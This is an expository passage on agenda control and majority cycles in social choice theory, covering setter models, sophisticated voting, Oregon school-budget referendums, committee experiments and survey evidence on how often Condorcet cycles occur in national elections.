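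In a space of policies, covering can constrain a setter severely. If the default lies among the voters' ideal points and those points are close together, she can move policy only a short way from where it started, and the distance shrinks to nothing as the voters' ideals converge. *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice*, which McKelvey published in 1986, concerns the uncovered set, meaning the policies that no other policy covers. He showed that this set contains the outcomes of three quite different processes:

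- two candidates competing for a large electorate,
- small committees whose members cooperate,
- legislatures of sophisticated voters in which the agenda emerges from the process itself.

Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, found the exact conditions for a policy to win under an amendment procedure with sophisticated voters. These conditions exclude all covered policies and can exclude some uncovered ones. McKelvey, who proved the best-known chaos result, also found that outcomes might depend rather little on the institution.

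These limits hold for amendment agendas, but committees and legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other kinds, as *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out. A setter who can choose any agenda that common parliamentary practice allows has more influence, even if voters are strategic. With the four policies, for example, she can get her favourite, w, from sophisticated voters using a fixed list. Suppose that accepting any proposal ends the voting, and she lists w, then x, then y. If the voters reach the last vote, y beats z. In the vote before that, they are therefore choosing between x and y, and x passes. In the opening vote they are choosing between w and x, so w passes at once.

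### A setter who adapts each proposal to the last vote

A chair usually does not have to publish every proposal in advance, so she can see how a vote goes before deciding what to bring up next. But this also means she cannot bind herself. If she promises to propose y in the last round, she may prefer something else when the time comes, and sophisticated voters will know that. It isn't obvious whether she gains or loses overall.

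Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) answer the question for the amendment procedure with a known number of rounds in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. (An earlier version was titled *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022).) In their model, only the setter makes proposals, and neither she nor the voters can commit to future choices. Everyone knows everyone's preferences, and each voter votes as if their own vote were decisive.

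The four-policy example with three rounds can be solved by working backwards from the last round. With one round left, the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that beat the current default. With more rounds left, everybody can work out what accepting or rejecting a proposal would lead to. The table gives the final outcome for each default.

| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
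|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With one round left, a default of z leads to y, because only y beats z. In the same way, a default of y leads to x, and a default of x leads to w. If the default is w, the agenda setter leaves it alone.

When two rounds remain and the default is z, rejecting the agenda setter's proposal keeps z in place, and the final round then leads to y. If she proposes y and the voters accept it, the final round leads to x. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so y passes and the outcome is x. She can't get w, because a majority prefers y, which they would get by rejecting her proposal.

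Suppose three rounds are left, the default is z, and the agenda setter proposes y. If the voters reject y, they are in the position just described and end up with x. If they accept it, two rounds remain with y as the default, and the table shows that they end up with w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes.

She then proposes x and finally w, and both pass. These are the same three proposals that worked on sincere voters, but here the voters accept them knowing where they lead. Each vote decides whether the final policy will be w or x, and voters 1 and 3 form the majority for w every time. Being free to adapt her proposals gets her w instead of the x she got with a fixed list, although all three voters like w less than z, the policy they started with.

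Voters 1 and 3 both prefer z to w, but they cannot secure z by rejecting the setter's proposals. If z survived to the last round, she would propose y, which voter 3 prefers to z. Voter 3 cannot credibly promise to reject y, so the result would be y, voter 1's worst outcome. The voters' inability to commit benefits the setter and matters more here than her own. She might do much worse if voters could form a bloc with binding promises, but Ali and colleagues leave that question open.

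The general result depends on a condition called manipulability. A choice problem is manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority of voters strictly prefer to it. The example satisfies the condition, since she and a majority prefer y to z, x to y and w to x. With a finite list of options and no ties in anyone's preferences, she gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium and from every default, given enough rounds, if and only if the problem is manipulable. One round fewer than the number of options is always enough. The argument is the same as in the table. Each extra round moves the outcome up her ranking, to her favourite among the policies that beat the previous outcome, and under manipulability this stops only when she reaches her favourite policy overall.

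### How often a setter has this power

Ali and colleagues show that standard models of politics satisfy manipulability, although the condition looks demanding. When policies vary along three or more dimensions and voters prefer policies closer to their ideal points, manipulability holds for almost every arrangement of those points. In particular, it holds whenever no four ideal points lie in one plane, whichever three dimensions are considered.

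The geometric argument for three dimensions starts from any policy that is not the setter's favourite and the plane through it at right angles to the direction she wants to go. A very small move within that plane leaves her almost as well off. For any line in the plane through the current policy, at most two voters are neutral between its two sides, and the rest are odd in number, so more of them favour one side than the other. A move towards that side, tilted slightly to win over one of the neutral voters, has a majority. She then adds a step in her own direction, small enough that none of these voters changes sides, so both she and the majority prefer the new policy to the old one.

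This works even if the voters largely agree with each other and the setter's ideal point is far from all of theirs. She could hardly have moved such a group with a fixed agenda.

Problems of dividing money are also manipulable, and three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. Suppose the setter is a fourth person with no vote and no money, and the default gives the three voters $33, $33 and $34. In each round she proposes to take the largest remaining share for herself. She holds $34 after one round, $67 after two and the full $100 after three. Getting the full $100 depends on how voters behave when they are indifferent. In the first round, two of the voters can see that they will end up with nothing whether they accept or reject. The result requires that a voter who faces the same tie twice resolves it the same way both times. If indifferent voters accept her proposals only in the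 last two rounds, she may get only $67.

A setter can therefore gain by adding transfers or local projects to a bill, or by linking it to other issues. If a legislature is debating a question with one or two dimensions, she can add a third, even one on which the current policy already suits her. Once the combined problem is manipulable, she can get what she wants on every dimension.

### Where the result fails

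With one dimension, single-peaked preferences protect the median voter. If a policy lies between the median's ideal point and the setter's, a majority would object to moving it closer to the setter. With two dimensions, if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose, she always faces some policies that she cannot replace with ones that both she and a majority prefer. Two dimensions are enough for McKelvey's theorem, however, so majorities can cycle through the whole space without giving an adaptive setter everything she wants from sophisticated voters.

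A variation on the four policies shows how she can get stuck. Suppose the setter's ranking is unchanged, but x now beats every other policy and w now beats y. Starting from z, she always ends up with x, however many rounds there are. A setter who could bind herself to a fixed list would do better by proposing w and then y. Rejecting w would lead to y, and a majority prefers w to y, so w would pass, although x would beat it in a direct vote. The adaptive setter can't use this threat because voters know that she would propose x if z were still the default in the last round.

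She also needs a deadline. Economists have studied versions of the procedure in which she can go on making proposals indefinitely, and her power is much weaker there. In the original four-policy example, with z as the default, she then gets only y:

- If the default were ever x, she would propose w, and it would pass.
- A majority prefers y to w, so once y is the default, voters reject both w and x, because they know x would lead to w.
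- From z, then, the voters accept y and go no further.

In an endless process, the agenda setter cannot promise to stop at x, but a known final round lets her do so. If there are no ties and the list of options is finite, an endless process is never better for her than a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and several rounds before a deadline are never worse than one.

Some of the model's assumptions match how legislatures work. Deadlines are common, since a budget has to be in place when the year begins. Legislatures also revisit what they have passed before it takes effect. The American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to lapse in 2010, but Congress extended them to 2012 before they did. Ali and colleagues also cite findings that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more to the campaigns of legislators with procedural authority.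 This evidence fits their theory, but it would fit others too. A chair who refuses to bring a bill to a vote has influence without any cycle, and donors would pay for that as well. The weakest assumption is probably that only the setter can make proposals throughout, since real chairs keep that power only as long as their colleagues allow it.

### Why legislatures look stable

Legislatures mostly don't keep overturning their own decisions, although one would expect them to if majorities can lead to any outcome. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle 1979) offered an explanation in which members vote on one dimension at a time.

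Suppose three legislators must set spending on schools and roads, in billions of dollars. Their ideal combinations are (1, 2), (2, 6) and (6, 1), with schools first, and each prefers combinations closer to their ideal. The median ideal is 2 for each budget, so if the legislature votes on the budgets separately, it arrives at (2, 2) and stays there. A proposal to raise either budget alone gets only one vote. But (2, 2) is stable only because the rules don't allow a vote on changing both budgets at once. The combination (3, 3) is closer to the ideals of the second and third legislators, and would beat (2, 2) by two votes to one.

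Political scientists call such a point a structure-induced equilibrium, because the rules of procedure make it stable and the members' preferences alone would not. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* gives two examples of such rules: the power of committees to veto bills in their own area and the right of the Speaker of the House to set the agenda. Shepsle and Weingast reached a similar conclusion in the conference version of *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), where their main finding was that the way a legislature constructs its agendas limits what majorities can do.

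In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) agreed that institutions matter and argued that political scientists should study them because an equilibrium of preferences rarely, if ever, exists. But he called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants", because people choose their rules and prefer those that produce the results they want. If two of the three legislators want (3, 3), they have a reason to abolish the rule that prevents a vote on it.

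The three-voter cycle shows how far this objection can go. Suppose the voters first choose which option to hold back until the final vote, and everyone then votes sincerely. Whichever option they hold back wins, so a voter who prefers A to B also prefers the agenda that holds back A to the one that holds back B. Majority preferences over the three agendas therefore form the same cycle as majority preferences over the options, and letting the voters choose the agenda does not solve the problem.

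The objection is strongest when a rule affects a single decision whose result everyone can foresee. Most legislative rules cover hundreds of future decisions, and a member who would gain from ending the separate votes today may lose from it next year. Changing a rule also takes time, and often a vote that those who control the agenda can block. These are good reasons to expect rules to outlast the majorities that made them, as Riker's word "constants" allows. But they explain only why an outcome such as (2, 2) lasts. A majority still prefers (3, 3), and whoever wrote the rule about separate votes did much to keep that majority from getting it.

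## Power over which options are offered

The rule that kept (3, 3) from a vote limited what the legislators could choose. In Vannucci's terms, it controlled the agenda's content, not its structure. Control over content can affect the outcome even without a majority cycle. When majority preferences form a consistent ranking with a Condorcet winner at the top, that option can still win only if it is put to a vote, and the agenda setter may prefer not to offer it.

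### Take it or leave it

Suppose a town sets its school budget on a scale from 0 to 10. The median voter wants 4. The school board wants 10, and only the board may propose a budget. If the voters reject the proposal, the budget is 0. Each voter prefers budgets closer to their ideal and votes yes when indifferent.

The board proposes 8, and it passes. The median voter wants 4, which is as far from 8 as from 0, and votes yes, as does everyone who wants more. A proposal above 8 would fail because the median voter and everyone who wants less would vote no.

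With five voters whose ideals are 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9, the proposal of 8 beats 0 by three votes to two. Yet 4 is the Condorcet winner. It would beat 0 by four votes to one and 8 by three to one, with the voter at 6 indifferent. The preferences are single-peaked, so the board has no cycle to exploit. The median voter can't hold out for 4 because nobody will propose it.

This model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). If the status quo q is below the median voter's ideal budget m, the median voter accepts any budget up to 2m − q. The setter gets that amount or her own ideal, whichever is lower.

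| Budget if voters reject | Board proposes | Final budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | nothing | 4 |
| 6 | nothing | 6 |

The setter gets more when the fallback is worse. The one-for-one trade in the table depends on voters disliking overspending and underspending equally, but Romer and Rosenthal prove that, for any single-peaked preferences, lowering a fallback that is already below the median voter's ideal never lowers the approved budget.

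Suppose the law let the board levy taxes for a budget of 3 without asking voters. The board could then get only 5, which four of the five voters prefer to 8. A majority can therefore be better off when officials may impose some tax without its consent. Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to a proposal then before the US Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. They warned that a zero base might strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline if a majority would hate to lose their programmes.

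The fallback need not lie on the same scale as the proposals. In another of their examples, a highway department offers to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one so expensive that they all would have preferred something cheaper. If the old bridge is tolerable, majorities may cycle even though preferences over spending on the new one are single-peaked. Voters who want a very cheap bridge and voters who want a very expensive one can join to keep the old bridge instead of the median voter's choice. The old bridge then loses to some other design. In that case the setter's monopoly at least produces a decision, which Romer and Rosenthal count in its favour.

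### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test the model in Oregon. A school district there could raise a certain sum each year without a vote but needed the voters' approval for more. The sum started from a base related to what the district spent in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year, so by 1978 it was about 37 times the base. The base varied widely between districts, and no later school board could change it.

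If school boards used the fallback budget as a threat, districts with a low fallback, set by what they spent in 1916, should spend more, whereas under open competition between proposals the 1916 figure should hardly matter. Later work did find higher spending where the fallback was lower. This is fairly good evidence because the boards had not chosen their fallbacks, but it compares different districts, and one that spent little in 1916 may have spent more later because it had grown quickly.

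A change in Oregon's rules allowed a better test. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, explain that until 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low, but from 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. They find that this sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback, so the threat seems to have been real. The safety net would not have undone the threat's past effects, though. In the example, a board that had already won 8 would have 8 as its new fallback, and voters who wanted 4 could only wait for inflation to reduce its real value.

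The basic model also assumes a single vote and a setter who knows what voters want. Oregon's boards could go back to the voters a limited number of times after a defeat. *If at First You Don't Succeed*, by Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, includes these repeated votes in a statistical model that estimates, among other things, how much the setter learns about voters from a failed referendum. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the board thinks the median voter's ideal budget is equally likely to be 3 or 4. A proposal of 6 is sure to pass, while 8 passes half the time, for an average budget of 4. With two tries, the board can propose 8 and then, if that fails, 6, for an average of 7. However, a median voter who wants 4 and expects the second vote should reject 8 to get 6, so repeated votes help an uncertain setter only as long as voters don't anticipate the next proposal.

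Even a vote on a monopolist's proposal may restrain spending compared with no vote. *The effects of voter control on budget outcomes* (Ebdon 2000) compared school districts in New York State that must hold budget referendums with districts that need not, and found that total spending was 5.5 per cent higher in the districts without referendums, other things equal. The districts may differ in ways that the regression misses, but the direction is what the model predicts, because a board that needs no approval could take 10.

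### Keeping an option off the ballot

When the fallback is 6, the board in the example proposes nothing. Three of the five voters prefer 4 to 6, so a proposal of 4 would pass, but the board prefers 6. Political scientists call it gatekeeping when the setter gets its way by refusing to hold a vote. Kurrild-Klitgaard cites the impeachment of President Clinton as an obvious case. The leadership of the House of Representatives refused to allow a vote on an alternative that it knew would pass.

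Gatekeeping works with separate options as well as with budgets. Of the nine voters in the earlier example, four rank the options A, B, C; three rank them C, B, A; and two rank them B, C, A. B beats both rivals head-to-head, but a chair who favours C can leave B out, and C then beats A by 5 to 4. This works whether the voters are sincere or sophisticated, because with only two options left no voter gains by voting against their true preference. Leaving options out helps a chair only if the chair's favourite can beat what remains, so it doesn't help a chair who favours A, which loses to both B and C.

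The obvious defence is to let others add proposals. Romer and Rosenthal asked whether competition for the setter's position would bring the result back to the median voter's ideal, and left the question open. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton later studied agendas that form in equilibrium instead of coming from a single setter. They find that, for any efficient voting rule, the possible outcomes are the same as those of the agendas that include every option. Under the amendment procedure with sophisticated voters, this leads to the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so in the school example the budget would be 4. This happens only if adding a proposal is easy enough. Romer and Rosenthal thought their model might fit even California's popular initiatives, which any citizen may start, because getting a new measure onto the ballot is very expensive.

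### Near-duplicates

A setter can also gain by adding options. Suppose six of ten voters prefer A to B and the other four prefer B. A setter who wants B to win under plurality rule can add A*, which is almost the same as A. If A's six supporters split evenly, A and A* get three votes each and B wins with four.

Under the Borda count, the trick is to copy one's own favourite. With only A and B, A wins by six points to four. Now add B*, which every voter ranks just below B:

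- Six voters rank the options A, B, B*.
- Four voters rank them B, B*, A.

A gets 12 points, B gets 14 and B* gets 4. B wins because its supporters now place A two steps below it, while A's supporters place B only one step below A. With more copies, B can win with fewer supporters. If only one voter in ten preferred B, nine copies would be enough for B to beat A by 91 points to 90.

Adding copies of an option does not change head-to-head majorities. A still beats B by six votes to four, and it beats each of the copies too. A's supporters can also defend themselves by agreeing in advance to back A and ignore A*, which is one purpose of party primaries. Under the Borda count, they can add copies of A in return. Both defences take organisation, and a setter who controls the list can refuse to add the copies. The same arithmetic matters for reward models, since raters often compare close variants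 of the same response.

### New issues that split a majority

A politician can raise a new issue, one form of Riker's heresthetic, without holding office or controlling the ballot. According to Kurrild-Klitgaard, Riker thought this might be the most common form.

Suppose 100 voters choose between two candidates, L and R, and care only about taxes. Sixty of them prefer L. R then starts to talk about a planned airport. Twenty-five of L's supporters agree with R about the airport and care more about it than about taxes, so they switch to R. Five of R's supporters switch to L for the same reason. R now wins by 60 to 40, although no voter has changed their mind about taxes or the airport. This reversal doesn't involve a cycle, since there are only two candidates. Kurrild-Klitgaard cites work by Feld, Merrill and Grofman on the American presidential election of 2000, which finds that changes in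 how much weight voters give to each issue can reverse a majority even when neither candidate changes position.

If the new issue adds options, it can also produce a cycle, as in Mackie's example of a minority that introduces a third option. A "killer amendment" can defeat a bill through a cycle or through strategic voting. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators support a bill. An opponent proposes an amendment that 25 of those supporters like and 35 dislike, and 20 of the 35 would rather have no bill than the amended one. The 40 opponents vote for the amendment, which passes by 65 to 35. The amended bill then fails by 60 to 40. If the opponents really prefer the amended bill to the original, majority preferences cycle. If they dislike the amended bill more than the original, the original is the Condorcet winner, and they defeated it by voting strategically.

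The 25 supporters of the bill who liked the amendment could have saved the bill by foreseeing that the amendment would lead to its defeat and voting against the amendment, though that vote may be hard to explain to constituents who also like the amendment. Mogens Pedersen argues that a manoeuvre of this kind probably kept judicial review out of the Danish constitution of 1849.

Mackie (2003), in *New dimensions*, objects that such stories prove little unless manipulation is frequent, harmful and irremediable. The killer amendment has a remedy, at least in principle. It is harder to say whether the airport example involves harm. If 25 voters cared more about the airport than about taxes, R's victory is what they wanted, and the earlier majority for L existed only because nobody had asked them about the airport. Riker could reply that R chose the issue because it would win, not because it mattered,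 but an issue can only split voters if they already care about it. Of the methods here, raising a new issue seems to me the hardest to call an abuse.

 

### Committees that followed a written agenda

The best-known test of agenda power took place at a flying club. Michael Levine and Charles Plott, who were members, helped write the agenda for a meeting to decide which aircraft the club should own, and published their account in 1977. Plott and Levine (1978) recall in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members still disagreed strongly, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott successfully used the agenda to lead the meeting to the fleet they wanted.

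With hundreds of fleets, members cannot vote on every pair, so the agenda divides the options into groups and members vote on which group to keep. The setter can then influence the outcome even when there is no cycle and every option is included. Suppose the chair first asks the same nine voters whether to choose B or to choose between A and C. If all voters back the group that contains their favourite, B loses by 7 to 2, although it would beat either rival alone. C then beats A.

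The trick depends on how people choose between groups of options. If they instead reject the group that contains their last choice, all nine vote to keep B, since everyone's last choice is A or C. Plott and Levine's model included both kinds of voter, and a third kind who compares the average value of the groups. A setter therefore has to guess how members choose between groups as well as which options they prefer.

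Nobody can tell from a single meeting what another agenda would have produced, so Plott and Levine moved to the laboratory. In an experiment, researchers can pay participants according to what the group chooses, so they know everyone's preferences and can see whether the agenda changed the result. Plott and Levine concluded that within some range of circumstances, control of the agenda alone is enough to control the decision, but that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

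Earlier experiments on agenda influence had severely restricted conversation among committee members, and several theories suggested that the agenda would matter less if people could talk. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (Cohen, Levine and Plott, 1978) describes an experiment designed to encourage discussion, in which the agenda was still a predominant factor. Discussion evidently does not remove the agenda's influence on a committee that still follows it.

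Later experiments looked at who may make proposals. *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared simple majority rule with a closed rule, which restricts the motions members can bring. Under both rules, the committees' choices were predicted fairly well by the core, which is the set of outcomes that no group with the power to make a change would want to replace. In the school example, only 4 is in the core under open majority voting. If the board must agree to every proposal, the core runs from 4 to 10, because any move from a point in that range would hurt either the board or a majority. The experiment also induced preferences without money, and the results compared well with those from paid committees.

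Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, went further and let a designer choose the subcommittees, chairs and voting rules. The designer could steer decisions towards his own preferences, yet participants thought the procedure fair. This supports Riker's suspicion that people may not notice manipulation, although they may also have thought the procedure fair because the rules were open and applied to everyone.

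Members who do notice manipulation can retaliate. In *Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) had laboratory committees vote on a series of independent bills. Members could return favours, voting for a colleague's bill because the colleague had voted for theirs, and this gave the chair new ways to profit from the agenda. But members who return favours may also punish a chair who manipulates the agenda, which can prevent the manipulation. These experiments show that agenda power works on real people and is weakest where members can retaliate, but they don't show how often real chairs succeed.

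### What a consistent collective ranking removes

A collective ranking without cycles makes control of structure virtually inconsequential, as Vannucci puts it, but leaves control of content.

Content control can work in two ways, and Arrow's independence condition blocks only one of them. A setter can leave out the option that would have won, which works under any rule. She can also add or remove a third option to change how the others compare, as with B* or D's withdrawal in the example of 21 voters. This second method works only under rules that violate independence. According to Vannucci, Arrow's main argument for the condition was that it prevents agenda manipulation.

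Vannucci shows that a group can get much of this protection without independence by having members rank all the admissible options at the same time as they propose which ones should be on the agenda. The group works out its collective ranking from these full rankings, then uses it to order the options that made the agenda. Vannucci's results concern rules built on majorities and quotas, but the Borda example illustrates the idea. If D drops out after all 21 voters have ranked it, B still leads C by 44 points to 38, because the scores still come from the ballots that included D.

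The drawback is that people must rank options that may never come up. If the group instead sets the agenda first and asks only about the options on it, Vannucci finds that protection from manipulation does require independence. Adding a very weak demand that the result respond to more than one person's preferences leaves only one rule, which declares every option tied whatever anyone thinks.

Even the first method needs a list of admissible options. Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure supplies it, and whoever controls that procedure can still leave out the Condorcet winner before anyone ranks the options.

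## How often majorities cycle, and Riker's historical cases

Controlling the order of votes mostly matters when majorities cycle, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. Theorists calculated how often cycles would occur among imaginary voters long before anyone had good data on real ones, and Riker built on their figures.

### If every ranking were equally likely

If each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others, the chance of a majority cycle with three voters and three options is 5.6 per cent, because 12 of the 216 possible profiles are cyclical. With three options and very many voters, the chance rises to about 8.8 per cent.

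That limit comes from a short calculation. A voter who ranks A above B must hold one of three rankings: A, B, C or A, C, B or C, A, B. Two of the three also put A above C, so if A beats B it will probably beat C too. In a large electorate, A's margins over B and C are approximately normally distributed, with a correlation of 1/3, and the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or 30.4 per cent. B and C each have the same chance, so a Condorcet winner exists 91.2 per cent of the time and a cycle occurs the rest of the time.

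The chance that no option beats all the rest, so that there is no Condorcet winner, is 17.5 per cent with four options and about 25 per cent with five. Kurrild-Klitgaard notes that it approaches certainty as the number of options grows.

These figures describe an electorate with no leanings. Every head-to-head contest is a tie on average, so chance decides the winner and can easily produce a cycle. A mild shared pattern in voters' preferences changes this. Suppose voters see three options as left, middle and right. Each of the four rankings that do not put the middle option last has 20 per cent of the voters, and each of the other two has 10 per cent. The middle option then beats both of the others by 60 to 40, and in a sample of a thousand voters chance would almost never overturn margins that large.

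A fifth of these voters rank the middle option last, so the group's preferences are not single-peaked and Black's theorem does not apply. To avoid a cycle, it is enough that most voters roughly follow the left–right order. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that cycles are also rather rare in later calculations that let voters be indifferent between options or let groups of voters think alike.

### Survey evidence from 253 elections

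Ballots in national elections rarely contain full rankings, so researchers have to reconstruct voters' rankings from surveys. The broadest attempt so far, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), uses data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a research programme that surveys voters in many countries with the same questions after national elections. Respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale from dislike to like.

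Barbaro and Kurella turned each respondent's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing unrated parties last. For every pair of parties, they counted how many respondents preferred one to the other. Their data cover 424,413 respondents and 253 elections in 59 countries up to 2021. They compared parties in parliamentary elections and candidates in presidential elections.

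They found no cycle that left any of 212 parliamentary elections without a Condorcet winner, and one such cycle among 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011.

A sample of some 1,700 people can miss a cycle by chance, or show one that the electorate does not have. Barbaro and Kurella therefore drew 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and looked for a cycle in every one. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle. Only Peru's 2011 election, with about 18 per cent, and Iceland's 2003 election, with about 11 per cent, had cycles in a noteworthy share of samples. Many of the Icelandic respondents had given several parties the same rating, and when Barbaro and Kurella broke such ties by adding a small random number to every rating, Iceland's figure fell to 2 per cent.

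The Peruvian presidential election looks less like a cycle on closer inspection, because only about 26 per cent of the new samples showed one. For some elections the survey also supplies weights that correct for under-represented groups of voters. With those weights, none of Peru's 10,000 samples contained a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 per cent of them. In Croatia's 2007 election, however, weighting raised the share of samples with cycles to 11.4 per cent. Since weights are missing for many elections, a few more borderline cases may have gone undetected, but nothing suggests that there are many.

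Cycles among parties that lose to the Condorcet winner were also rare. Of roughly 8,000 possible sets of three parties or candidates, five formed a cycle. If voters' rankings had been random, about 700 would have.

### Why close contests did not produce cycles

Cycles are rare even where margins are small. The Dutch election of 2017, the closest three-way contest in the data, helps to show why. Among 938 respondents, 342 preferred the centre-left party D66 to the conservative VVD and 327 the reverse. The VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly led GroenLinks, so there was no cycle.

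One way to get a cycle is for GroenLinks to overtake the VVD and the VVD to overtake D66. Only respondents who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last would help with both changes, and there were only 50 of them. Reversing both majorities would take sixteen more. Drawing sixteen extra respondents who all hold this uncommon ranking is practically impossible, and people with other rankings help with only one of the changes or work against them. Fewer than 20 per cent of respondents put D66 last among the three.

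Close margins leave it uncertain who the Condorcet winner is. In Germany in 2013, the Christian Democrats led the Social Democrats by 799 to 772, and the Social Democrats came out ahead in about a quarter of the new samples. But in all 10,000 samples, one of the two parties beat every other party.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the general pattern to ideology. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from them on the left–right scale. The statistical model explains over 80 per cent of the variation in ratings when it allows for differences between respondents and between elections, and distance alone explains about half. Their other analyses found three underlying dimensions of opinion in 49 per cent of elections and two in another 34 per cent. So voters in most of these countries do not simply line up from left to right, yet there is nearly always a Condorcet winner.

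### Elections in which a cycle seems more likely

Other cross-national studies mostly agree. Barbaro and Kurella report that Lachat and Laslier (2024) found almost no cycles in party elections. Desai and Kalandrakis's (2025) study of 196 parliamentary elections is harder to compare. They found no strict Condorcet winner in the vast majority of cases, but they always found at least one party that no rival beat. This rules out a cycle in which every party loses to some rival.

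Exact ties are unlikely in large surveys, so the two studies presumably define a win differently. Suppose 45 per cent of voters prefer one party, 40 per cent prefer another and 15 per cent are indifferent. The first party wins by Barbaro and Kurella's definition, although it lacks a majority of all voters. If Desai and Kalandrakis required something like a majority of all voters, several parties would often be unbeaten. Even without a cycle, bargaining or procedure would then have to settle which of them governs.

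Barbaro and Kurella name only two national elections in which earlier research probably did find a cycle, the Danish election of 1994, which Kurrild-Klitgaard analysed in 2008, and the American presidential election of 2016, which Potthoff and Munger analysed in 2021. Neither is among the 253 elections in the new study, so it does not refute either finding. The international survey began in 1996, and its American questionnaires usually asked about only two candidates, while a cycle needs at least three. Adding both elections to the total would still leave cycles in only about one election in a hundred.

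Kurrild-Klitgaard also describes a possible cycle in the Romanian presidential election of 2009, which Warren D. Smith inferred from head-to-head polls of the leading candidates. In those polls Crin Antonescu beat Traian Băsescu, Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană, and Geoană beat Antonescu. Smith thinks it more than 99 per cent likely that the electorate had at least one cycle. Both cycles he identifies depend on Băsescu beating Geoană. Băsescu did win the official runoff, but by 50.33 per cent to 49.66, and there may have been fraud. Separate polls also question different people on different days, so a change of opinion during the campaign can look like a cycle.

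Kurrild-Klitgaard asks whether such cases are rare or just rarely observable. For national elections between parties, the survey evidence now suggests they are rare.

### What party ratings leave out

Barbaro and Kurella's respondents rated the parties or candidates that stood. A Condorcet winner among those may still lose to a policy that nobody offered. For example, suppose three parties each campaign for the ideal budget of one of our three legislators, who want (1, 2), (2, 6) and (6, 1) for schools and roads. The party that offers (1, 2) beats each rival by two votes to one, so there is a Condorcet winner and no cycle. But (3, 3) would beat (1, 2) if someone proposed it, because the second and third legislators both prefer it.

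This explains how parties can have a stable order even where opinion has several dimensions and, by McKelvey's theorem, there is almost certainly no stable order over the whole space of policies. Voters at an election choose among a few parties, but McKelvey's setter can propose any point in the space, so rating data are little evidence of what the setter could do.

Ratings also miss cycles among bundles of policies. Suppose three regions of equal size each want a local project that is worth 5 to its own region and costs every region 2. North and East can pass a bill for both of their projects, gaining 1 each while West loses 4. North and West would then prefer to drop East's project. But East and West would rather have no projects than North's alone, and with no projects, North and East would again prefer their joint bill. A survey asking people in these regions to rate three parties would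 not reveal this cycle unless the parties had campaigned on those particular bundles.

This gap is serious because legislatures regularly bargain over bundles. Barbaro and Kurella note that their design does not capture cycles among individual candidates within a district. They also treat each country as a single district, because they want to know what voters prefer regardless of how the electoral system divides them.

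Another omission concerns candidates who drop out before the general election. In *Public Choice Defended*, the legal scholar Levmore suspects that cycles are common in American presidential primaries with many candidates, where plurality voting hides them. His examples do not quite show this. He doubts that Jimmy Carter in 1976 or Ronald Reagan in 1980 would have beaten every rival in their own party head-to-head. Even if he is right, some other candidate might have done so, in which case there was no cycle. He also suggests that John McCain could have beaten both George W. Bush and John Kerry in 2004. If so, McCain was the Condorcet winner among the three, and the problem was his absence from the ballot rather than a cycle.

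### Voting rules disagree more often

Riker's argument also relied on different voting rules picking different winners from the same preferences. The same survey data suggest this happens much more often than cycles do. Barbaro and Kurella checked how often the Condorcet winner came first in the actual election and how often a winning party joined the government.

| Type of election | Elections | Condorcet winner came first | Condorcet winner joined the government |
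|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary, plurality | 26 | 68% | 92% |
| Parliamentary, proportional | 135 | 61% | 89% |
| Parliamentary, mixed | 51 | 82% | 98% |
| Presidential | 41 | 79% | – |

Under proportional representation, coming first matters less than joining a coalition, and Condorcet winners usually join one. In the Netherlands in 2010, D66 was the Condorcet winner with only 7 per cent of the vote. Small centrist parties like it are many voters' second choice. Presidents cannot share office this way, and about one presidential election in five went to someone other than the Condorcet winner. Vicente Fox won in Mexico in 2000 although, on these ratings, he would have lost to every rival head-to-head, which is odd enough to raise some doubt about that survey's ratings.

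The Borda count agrees with head-to-head majorities much more often, picking the Condorcet winner in 93.4 per cent of cases. For Borda and Condorcet, this supports the claim that the common rules tend to agree on real preferences. Mackie, in *Is Democracy Impossible?*, attributes that agreement to people's rankings being at least mildly correlated. The data support the claim less well if plurality is counted as a reasonable rule.

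### Why the congressional record cannot settle the matter

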